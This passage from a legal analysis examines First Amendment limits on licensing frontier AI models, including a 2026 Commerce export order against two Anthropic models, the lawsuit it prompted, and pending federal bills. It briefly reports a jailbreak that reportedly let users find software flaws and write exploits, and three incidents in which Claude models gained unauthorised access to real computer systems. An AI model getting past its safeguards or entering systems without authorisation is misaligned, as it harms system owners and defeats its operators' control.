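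The approach has two drawbacks. A short deadline may force officials to decide before they understand a new model, and a burden of proof on the government may lead them to approve one whose dangers they suspect but can't prove. Legislators who accept Vagle's principle must still choose between *Freedman*'s full set of protections and the lighter set from *Littleton*. A fast appeal also can't cure an unconstitutional ground for refusing a licence.

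### A 90-day review, and the same scheme repaired

Suppose Congress creates a licensing office for models trained above a computing threshold. The office has 90 days to decide, and it may refuse a licence if release "would not serve the public interest". The developer must prove that the model is safe. If the office refuses, the developer must appeal within the office before going to court, and the office has no deadline for deciding the appeal.

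A developer applies on January 4 to publish a model's weights, and the office refuses on April 4, citing "security concerns". The internal appeal takes three months. If the courts take as long as they did in the Maryland film case, the developer will get a first ruling after another four months and a final one two months after that. Even if the developer wins, it will have waited about a year, and few people may still want the model.

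The 90-day period probably would not invalidate the licence requirement. It is longer than Littleton's 40 days or Chicago's 28, but the Supreme Court has never set a maximum, testing a complex model takes time, and a developer can apply before the model is finished. The missing deadline for the internal appeal is a more serious problem because it lets the office delay a case indefinitely and keep it from reaching a judge, which is unlawful even under the lighter rules for neutral business licences. If the licence is closely tied to expression, the public-interest standard would also be unlawful on its own, because it lets officials refuse a model for almost any reason.

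Congress could keep the 90-day review and repair the rest:

| Feature | Original scheme | Repaired scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusal | Release would not serve the public interest | Tests under a published standard show substantial help with listed attacks, beyond what available models already give |
| Time to decide | 90 days | 90 days from a complete application, with no further extension |
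| If the office misses the deadline | The developer keeps waiting | The developer may release the model unless a judge orders otherwise |
| Internal appeal | Compulsory, with no deadline | Optional |
| Going to court | The developer must sue | The office must sue within 10 days of refusing |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | On the office |
| Restraint during the lawsuit | Until the case ends | 30 days after the office sues, unless a judge finds enough evidence to extend it for a fixed period |

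Under the repaired scheme, a developer that applied on January 4 would know by April 4 whether the office objected. If it did, the office would have to sue by April 14, and the temporary restraint would end on May 14 unless a judge extended it. The law would also direct the courts to expedite the case and any appeal, and let lawyers with security clearances see secret test results.

People who worry about dangerous models would object most to the third row. An office with too few staff might miss a deadline, and released weights cannot be recalled. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the office enough money and letting it ask a judge for an emergency order when it needs more time. Letting the office extend its own deadline would restore the defect the Court found in Dallas.

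If a court regards the licence as a content-neutral regulation of a powerful machine, the repaired scheme should survive intermediate scrutiny, since it gives developers more protection than the Constitution requires. If the court thinks the tests judge protected speech by its content, the scheme meets most of *Freedman*'s procedural demands, but the office must still prove that the First Amendment allows it to suppress the particular model. If that model gives users rare and substantial help with a biological weapon, the office might succeed under strict scrutiny, but it would probably fail if the judge insisted on Justice Stewart's test of sure, direct and immediate damage.

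The office could improve its chances by asking the judge to stop only the publication of the weights, while letting the developer offer the model through its own servers with filters and checks on customers. Most users could then still write with the model and read its answers, and the office would have to defend only the restriction for which it had the strongest evidence.

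## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government required a licence for the use of a commercial AI model for the first time. It had no AI licensing law to rely on. The Commerce Department instead used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction within weeks, before any court had ruled on it.

### The letters of June 12 and June 26

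Anthropic announced the models on June 9. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safety guardrails, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The method reportedly let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. Export rules treat most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents as foreign, so a Canadian student in Ohio would count as foreign. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that a customer later alleged Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply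 or face civil and criminal penalties.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as a directive to suspend all foreign access. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, took the form of a licence requirement. This form made little difference on a Friday evening, when no company could have obtained a licence in time, but it would have allowed a court to review the order as a permit scheme.

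On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure. The letter did not address Fable 5. The government lifted the ban after several weeks of uncertainty, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Customers abroad had access again before the end of July.

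### How an "is informed" letter works

An "is informed" letter lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau does not have to publish a proposed rule or ask for comments first. It has often sent such letters to chip makers about customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters often precede a public rule and concern specific buyers, so a letter covering all foreign persons worldwide was new.

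Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. It could support restricting Chinese customers, but it is a poor basis for cutting off a hospital in Denmark.

The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), fits better. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, gives "is informed" notices as an example, and is not limited to listed countries. But it applies only to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. In 2018, Commerce asked for comments on artificial intelligence as a candidate. It is doubtful whether such an old and very general consultation could justify an order against two models three days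 after their announcement.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law covers items sent out of the country. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Commerce had to fit the use of a chatbot into one of these categories.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that model weights fit export controls most easily. But a customer who uses Fable over the internet never receives the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

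The case against treating access as an export relies largely on the bureau's past statements. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took this view of remote access to software and remain on the bureau's website. An agency can change its position, but courts normally expect it to acknowledge and explain the change.

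Commerce could answer that a rival with nothing more than access to a model can copy much of it through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Distillation also better justifies restricting accounts that send millions of questions than a ban that keeps a lawyer from asking one.

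In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the bureau does not yet have this power. But courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, since the sponsors may only have wanted to clarify existing law, so the bureau's own opinions are stronger evidence.

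### Outputs as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, which avoids the question of access. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If an answer from Fable supplies such information, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and Anthropic plainly releases it by sending it to a foreign user.

This theory is more consistent with the law than with the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. Most answers have nothing to do with such items. The government could argue that it had to stop all access because nobody can tell beforehand which answers will be dangerous, but it would then be regulating potential access again.

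The theory also makes the First Amendment problem worse, because treating the answer as the controlled item means that officials decide who may read a text based on the information in it. If the model were the controlled item, the government could say that it was regulating a powerful tool. Where the information also had peaceful uses, the *Edler* decision on arms exports would require proof that Anthropic knew or had reason to know of the recipient's prohibited purpose, and Anthropic would know that about very few customers.

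The government would have a stronger position on attack code that software runs automatically, because a court could treat such code as a tool under the software cases.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly escape the order under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which exempts published information and software. That exemption would help the developer of an open-weight model much more, because Anthropic sells answers to the public but does not publish the software that produces them, and a private answer to one customer is not published in the ordinary sense.

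### The government's security case

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, the company refused, and the government turned to export law as a last resort.

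Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

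But parts of Anthropic's statement support the government. The company wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a broad one eventually. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents suggest the underlying fear has some basis, though they don't show that the June jailbreak was dangerous. Mayer Brown criticises the order's legal basis but accepts that the public record supports a risk of misuse by foreign military intelligence services.

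A court would probably respect that judgment, as the Supreme Court respected Congress's predictions in *TikTok v. Garland*, especially because a network attack does not depend on anyone reading the model's output.

The government would have more trouble justifying the order's scope. The order made no exception for allies, and the shutdown cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order took very little away from foreign attackers. A judge applying intermediate scrutiny might accept that officials were dealing first with the one demonstrated weakness, but under strict scrutiny, leaving similar models on sale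 would count heavily against the government.

### Notice, reasons and review

If access to a model is tied closely enough to expression, the First Amendment's safeguards for licences apply. The June order lacked most of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | The June order |
|---|---|
| Notice | About 90 minutes, according to the customer's complaint |
| Reasons | No details of the security concern in the letter; Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
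| Standard | No published test for when a model needs a licence or how a developer can qualify for one |
| Deadline | Export rules generally give officials 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President |
| Court review | The government did not have to go to court, and the statute limits ordinary review |

The lack of a standard is the most serious defect, because it would invalidate even a neutral permit rule. Without one, Anthropic could not know how strong its safeguards had to be, and a judge could not have checked whether Commerce was treating Anthropic like its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that same month that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an independent assessment, with protection against favouritism. The June letter provided for neither the assessment nor the protection.

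Courts also had limited power to review the order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but it can't use the usual argument that a decision was arbitrary.

The government's best defence is urgency. If attackers were about to use a working jailbreak, a public comment period would have been absurd, and *Freedman* allows a short restraint that preserves the status quo until a judge rules. Commerce could have used that allowance by making the order expire after a week or two and asking a court for anything longer, but it kept control of both the evidence and the timing.

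### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued the government over the order on June 23 in the federal trial court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases, and it was building Fable 5 into its products. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

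*Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026) reports that Legion alleged the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which governs economic sanctions. The summary lists no First Amendment claim, but Legion's APA claim could still include a constitutional argument, because courts can set aside orders under the APA for violating the Constitution. If Legion did leave out the First Amendment, it omitted a claim that the limits on APA review would not have blocked.

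Legion's complaint did include an argument with a similar purpose, that the sanctions law's exemption for "informational materials" covered the models. The exemption forbids the President to regulate the import or export of such materials, directly or indirectly, whatever their format. Congress wrote it to protect the exchange of publications, films and other material with foreign countries.

The Harvard Law Review essay describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. That understates Legion's argument, because the Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4813(b), bars Commerce from using the Act against items the sanctions law exempts. Legion could therefore rely on the exemption even though Lutnick's letter cited only export law.

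The company also had helpful precedents involving TikTok, which, like a chatbot, gives its users information. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to ban the app under the sanctions law, but federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban, partly because TikTok carried films, photographs and news that the exemption protected.

The government had two good replies. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, reads the exemption as covering only material that already exists in finished form, and a chatbot writes its answer after the user asks. The exemption also excludes goods controlled for national security under an older export statute. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, so a judge would have had to decide whether the exclusion still applied.

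No judge decided any of this. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. Legion might have been able to continue, because the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) that the government cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping the challenged conduct. The government must also show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. But a small company has little reason to pay for a test case once it has its software back.

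### Who can sue when the developer complies

A company that depends on the government for contracts, licences and goodwill may prefer negotiating to suing. While the models were offline, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working with it to resolve the matter. If only the developer could sue, a court might never review an unlawful order.

A customer can sue if the order caused it a concrete injury that a court can remedy. To show causation, the complaint stated that Anthropic "took no independent action" and obeyed only under threat. That wording helps avoid the problem in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), where the plaintiffs claimed that federal officials had pressured social media companies into removing posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because the companies had their own reasons for removing content and the plaintiffs had not traced particular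 removals to the officials.

An American customer with no foreign staff would have had a slightly harder case. The order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, so the government could blame the company for shutting everyone out. But a shutdown was the predictable result of an order that restricted access by nationality and set a 90-minute deadline, and courts accept injuries caused by another company's predictable response to a government order.

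A First Amendment claim also depends on where the user is. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a customer in Toronto could not rely on the right to receive information. Foreign nationals who live in the United States can generally invoke the Amendment, and so can Americans who lost access. Anthropic could have asserted its own right to communicate with people abroad. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), a federal appeals court struck down government rules for certifying educational films to be distributed overseas, because officials judged the films by their content.

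*Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, the Rhode Island case on lists of unsuitable books, supports suits by people other than the company that officials contacted. The commission sent its notices to a distributor, but four publishers sued. The Supreme Court allowed the suit, reasoning that a distributor who loses a few titles may not think a lawsuit worthwhile. Anthropic's loss was much larger, so its customers can't rely on all of that reasoning, but they can still raise the concern that a supplier may comply because suing would cost more.

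### Voluntary review and informal pressure

Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. On June 26, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called the limited release a short-term step.

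Reports in August described another model-review framework, which the administration also treated as voluntary. Conner found that this framework was still unpublished in October.

A request is not a prior restraint if the company is free to refuse. Officials may ask a developer to wait, warn it about a danger and criticise it in public. The Rhode Island commission also called its notices advice, but it reminded distributors of its duty to recommend prosecutions, and the Supreme Court looked at what a distributor could expect if it ignored the notices.

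In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that an official may try to persuade a company but may not use regulatory power to coerce it into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with gun-rights groups. The NRA alleged that she also met executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring such groups. The Court found that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

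Lower courts usually consider four matters in deciding whether an official has crossed that line:

1. the official's wording and tone;
2. whether the company understood the message as a threat;
3. whether the official has regulatory power over the company;
4. whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

In a challenge to model review, the third point favours the challenger, since Commerce has shown that it will use export law against a model. Sacks's account is also relevant to the fourth point. If the administration asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable and restricted the model after the company refused, other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing is risky, even if nobody repeats the threat.

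That is not enough to prove coercion. The other developer may have agreed because it shared the government's concern or wanted to avoid a damaging incident. A challenger would need emails or testimony showing that officials linked the request to an export order, a contract or some other penalty. The framework's secrecy makes such evidence harder to find, and users may not know that officials asked for anything.

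The government could also argue that *Vullo* concerned an attack on a group's political advocacy, whereas model review concerns hacking. This distinction is fair for tests on computer networks. But the Rhode Island commission objected to novels and magazines as unsuitable for the young, and the Court did not require proof that it opposed their political views. If officials used the review to influence what a model tells users about an election, both decisions would fully apply, provided the court treated the model's answers as speech.

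### The rulings on the Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling against the government in a different dispute in 2026. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After talks failed in late February, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

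On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They relied instead on a loss of trust, citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

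On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on a designation under a separate statute. The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the designation. According to Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted only when the company rejected the disputed term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of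 Anthropic* (2026).

The two decisions differ on motive, but they also concerned different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude in its own systems. It is a weaker explanation for two of the measures Lin considered: the order to every federal agency and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

Neither court decided whether Claude's outputs are speech. The protected speech was Amodei's essays and interviews and the company's other public statements, all written or spoken by people. A lawyer who cited Lin's ruling as precedent for chatbots' speech rights would be misreading it.

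Anthropic could have alleged that the June export order was retaliation too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, writing that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked" the company out. But Commerce issued the order, apparently after another company reported a jailbreak, and relaxed it two weeks later. That sequence would favour the government under the appeals court's reasoning about causation. Anthropic could have claimed that the order was a prior restraint without proving Lutnick's motives, but it would first have had to persuade a judge that using Fable involves speech.

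## Federal proposals to approve or block frontier models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export law because Congress had never passed a statute on releasing AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most developed proposals for such a statute. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Other drafts range from requiring the government to win a court case before it blocks a model to prohibiting anyone from building some systems.

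### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is law. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require official approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs's office had announced the act in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer.

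The FRONTIER Act is older. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that version as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it. She says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally signed on to the new version.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In December, Hashim and colleagues still called SAFE the only bipartisan bill, so the Senate negotiators had apparently not introduced theirs by then.

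Politico published a draft by Anthropic on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now H.R. 10538, in September.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, and can fix constitutional defects when they do.

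| Proposal | What it controls | When it applies | Ground for blocking | Burden, and the model's position meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Before release | The regulator has not approved the model | The developer needs approval and cannot release the model without it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous frontier models | When the government decides to act | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards | The government has to act; the developer may go ahead until it does |
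| SAFE AI Act draft | Use inside and outside the company, growth in capabilities, inputs to development | Before internal or external deployment | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | The developer has to meet the standards; government testing comes first |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unsafe models | When the government decides to act | The model is unsafe | The government apparently has to act first |
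| Anthropic's draft | Dangerous models | When the government goes to court | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government has to persuade a judge; the developer may apparently go ahead until then |
| Superintelligence ban | Building and deploying superintelligence; developing other advanced AI | From the start of development | The system is superintelligent or has banned traits, or the department has not approved it | The developer needs permission and has to wait |

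Courts would closely examine an approval requirement's deadline for decisions and its timetable for court review. Hashim and colleagues give neither for MONITOR, FRONTIER or SAFE, and the sponsors' summary of the superintelligence ban also gives neither. Without a deadline, an approval requirement would have the same defect as the Dallas licensing ordinance in *FW/PBS*, even if a court regarded AI licences as neutral business permits.

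### Approval before release

MONITOR is the clearest licensing regime of the six. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes how that practice applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The model had a limited release in June, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to appeal, and a statute could provide both.

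Schiff has asked for such standards himself. In August he and four other Democratic senators complained to the administration about what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called its opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk. In a letter released by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), they asked what public process and standards governed restrictions on developing a model, releasing it or giving customers access to it. They argued that clear standards "will strengthen, not weaken, national security". A developer challenging MONITOR would surely quote that letter if the bill's own standards were vague.

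How the bill would fare depends on whether the First Amendment covers models, and how fully.

**If the First Amendment fully covers models**, releasing one is like publishing a book. The developer would argue that MONITOR makes everyone apply, even those with harmless models, and bars them from publishing until an official agrees. The government could cite *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961), in which the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a city could require exhibitors to submit films before showing them. *Freedman* added safeguards but left that power in place, so a requirement to submit models for testing could survive even under full coverage.

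The developer still has the better argument. The Court has never extended the film cases to books or newspapers, and it refused to give a new medium less protection in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors. Even if the Court allowed advance testing, *Freedman* would put the burden of proof on the regulator, so it would be hard for the regulator to justify suppressing every model that a developer has failed to prove safe.

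Thorlin argues that the Supreme Court has left only a narrow path to regulating open models, which is the most direct published objection to a bill of this kind. The objection is strongest under full coverage, because refusing to approve an open-weight model stops its publication altogether, while a developer that runs its model on its own servers can often satisfy the regulator by adding filters.

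**If the First Amendment partly covers models**, the answer depends on what the tests measure. A court might hold that users have a right to read a model's answers but that the weights are a machine. Or it might treat the whole model as expressive but still apply intermediate scrutiny to rules about what the model does. The government could then rely on the TikTok case to defend tests of whether a model breaks into networks or escapes its operator's control.

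The developer would reply that refusing approval also blocks harmless uses, but the developer can usually remove or block the dangerous ability and apply again. A court would be more troubled by tests that grade a model's written answers on a listed subject. It could strike down those tests and leave the rest of the system in place. Congress could make that easier by adding a severability clause, which says that the rest of the law survives if one part is struck down.

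**If models are not covered**, the approval requirement needs only a rational basis, and preventing attacks would easily qualify. The developer would still have some protection. A regulator who refused approval because the company's chief executive had criticised the government would be punishing human speech, which is what Judge Lin found the government had done to Anthropic. A developer could also argue that the regulator had misread the statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, so the regulator could not define "advanced" as broadly as it liked.

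MONITOR has another weakness under full or partial coverage, because independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would evaluate the models. In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha* (1970), a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked an ordinance that kept minors out of films the industry's rating board had classed as adult. A city may not give a private board's opinion the force of law without adequate standards. MONITOR could avoid this problem if officials set the tests, treated the private report as evidence and made the final decision themselves.

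### Emergency orders and limits on growth

SAFE avoids that difficulty because the government would test the models itself, through evaluators working inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit what they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and so in effect forbid fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors without human direction.

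Parts of these powers are easier to defend than a release permit, though the powers sound more drastic. Limits on computing power and rules that people must supervise automated research govern how a company runs its laboratory, not what a model writes. Government testing before internal use also does not affect the public's access to existing models. A limit on the growth of "capabilities" is harder to defend. If officials measured capability by how persuasively a model argues or how accurately it explains biology, the developer could say that the limit restricts the quality of speech.

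Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For much of that time, the Secretary could stop a model before the government had set safety standards for when a model is too dangerous. That would leave developers in much the same position as Anthropic in June. Hashim and colleagues object that 18 months is too long to wait for safety rules. It is also too long to leave an emergency power without standards. Congress could address both complaints by writing an interim definition of the emergency into the law and making each order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it.

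The FRONTIER Act raised a similar question from the start. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's models by emergency order, even for use inside the company. Such an order binds one company and comes after officials have identified a danger, so it is closer to an injunction than to a permit. But because an official issues it rather than a judge, a court would probably insist on the same quick review that *Freedman* requires if the order stopped protected speech.

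*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, calls the July version a "visibility bill at heart" because it mainly requires published safety information, audits and incident reports. Those duties are not prior restraints, but they may compel speech, which is a separate First Amendment problem. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require a business to disclose plain facts about its services. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A company reporting that its model broke into a server would be disclosing a plain fact, while a report on which of the model's opinions the company considers harmful would be more like the reports California required.

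The definition in the July version could also have covered small speakers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), counting both the original training and any later substantial modification. An activist who fine-tuned a large open-weight model to argue against the income tax might have become a frontier developer, if the change counted as substantial. That would have given challengers a sympathetic plaintiff. The sponsors saw the bill as a way to simplify the rules. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards and contrasted them with a patchwork of fifty state laws.

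Compulsory testing would burden speech less than any of these schemes if the government had no power to block a model's release. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2938* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model, but they would not need an official to approve the results. A court might still ask how long the testing took, since a developer who cannot release a model until a test ends is under a restraint until then.

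### A court order before any block

Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events in MONITOR by allowing a developer to release its model unless the government proves in court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

If the First Amendment fully covers models, this design is the safest of the six. Nobody needs permission, officials cannot delay a model by doing nothing, and a judge decides before any restraint begins. An order against a particular model would still be a prior restraint and need its own justification. The draft's term "imminent" matches Justice Stewart's demand for immediate damage, but "risk" is weaker than his requirement that damage "surely" result. A judge who followed Stewart would therefore have to ask for more proof than the draft requires, while one who preferred Learned Hand's formula could apply the draft as written.

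If the First Amendment partly covers models, the draft gives developers more protection than the Constitution does. The government would not have to prove imminent catastrophe to justify a content-neutral rule against releasing software that attacks networks. If the First Amendment does not cover models at all, Congress would be choosing to restrict the government where the First Amendment does not.

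Safety advocates object to that choice. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The comparison with current law is fair in one respect, because the June export order took effect without a judge's approval. But the order's legal basis was doubtful and no court upheld it, so the existing power might not survive a legal challenge. Whether the draft would weaken the government's power to stop a release also depends on whether officials could still use export law alongside it.

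Hashim's objection is strongest for open weights, because a developer may have published them by the time a danger is imminent enough to prove. The government would also need to know about the danger in advance, which requires good testing, but the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence.

Supporters of the design can answer that courts are able to act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, and an order issued without notice to the other side ordinarily lasts up to 14 days. In speech cases, officials must also try to notify the other side before going to the judge. The Supreme Court set aside a ten-day order against rallies by a white supremacist group in *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968) because officials had not done so. The government could easily meet this requirement, since notifying Anthropic or OpenAI takes one telephone call, but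 it could not easily use secret evidence to prove a catastrophic risk in an afternoon. A better draft would let a judge stop the release of weights for a few days on less proof, and keep the demanding standard for anything longer.

### A ban on building a system

The superintelligence ban would stop some systems from existing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term also covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

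A ban on building a model is easier to defend in one important way than a requirement to get a permit before releasing one, because the ban applies before there is anything to read. Training a model is mostly conduct, and a flat prohibition gives no official the power to favour one speaker over another. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and the comparison supports them on this point. A separate section of the Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2122, forbids private people to make or possess an atomic weapon, and nobody seriously argues that it violates the First Amendment. The constitutional objections have always been to the Act's section on disclosing information.

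The developer would answer with *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012). Illinois had made it a crime to record conversations without everyone's consent, and the ACLU wanted to record police officers at work in public. The state argued that it was regulating the act of recording, not speech. The federal appeals court in Chicago replied that a right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid people to make one. The developer could argue that a right to publish a model's output would likewise mean little if the government could forbid training the model.

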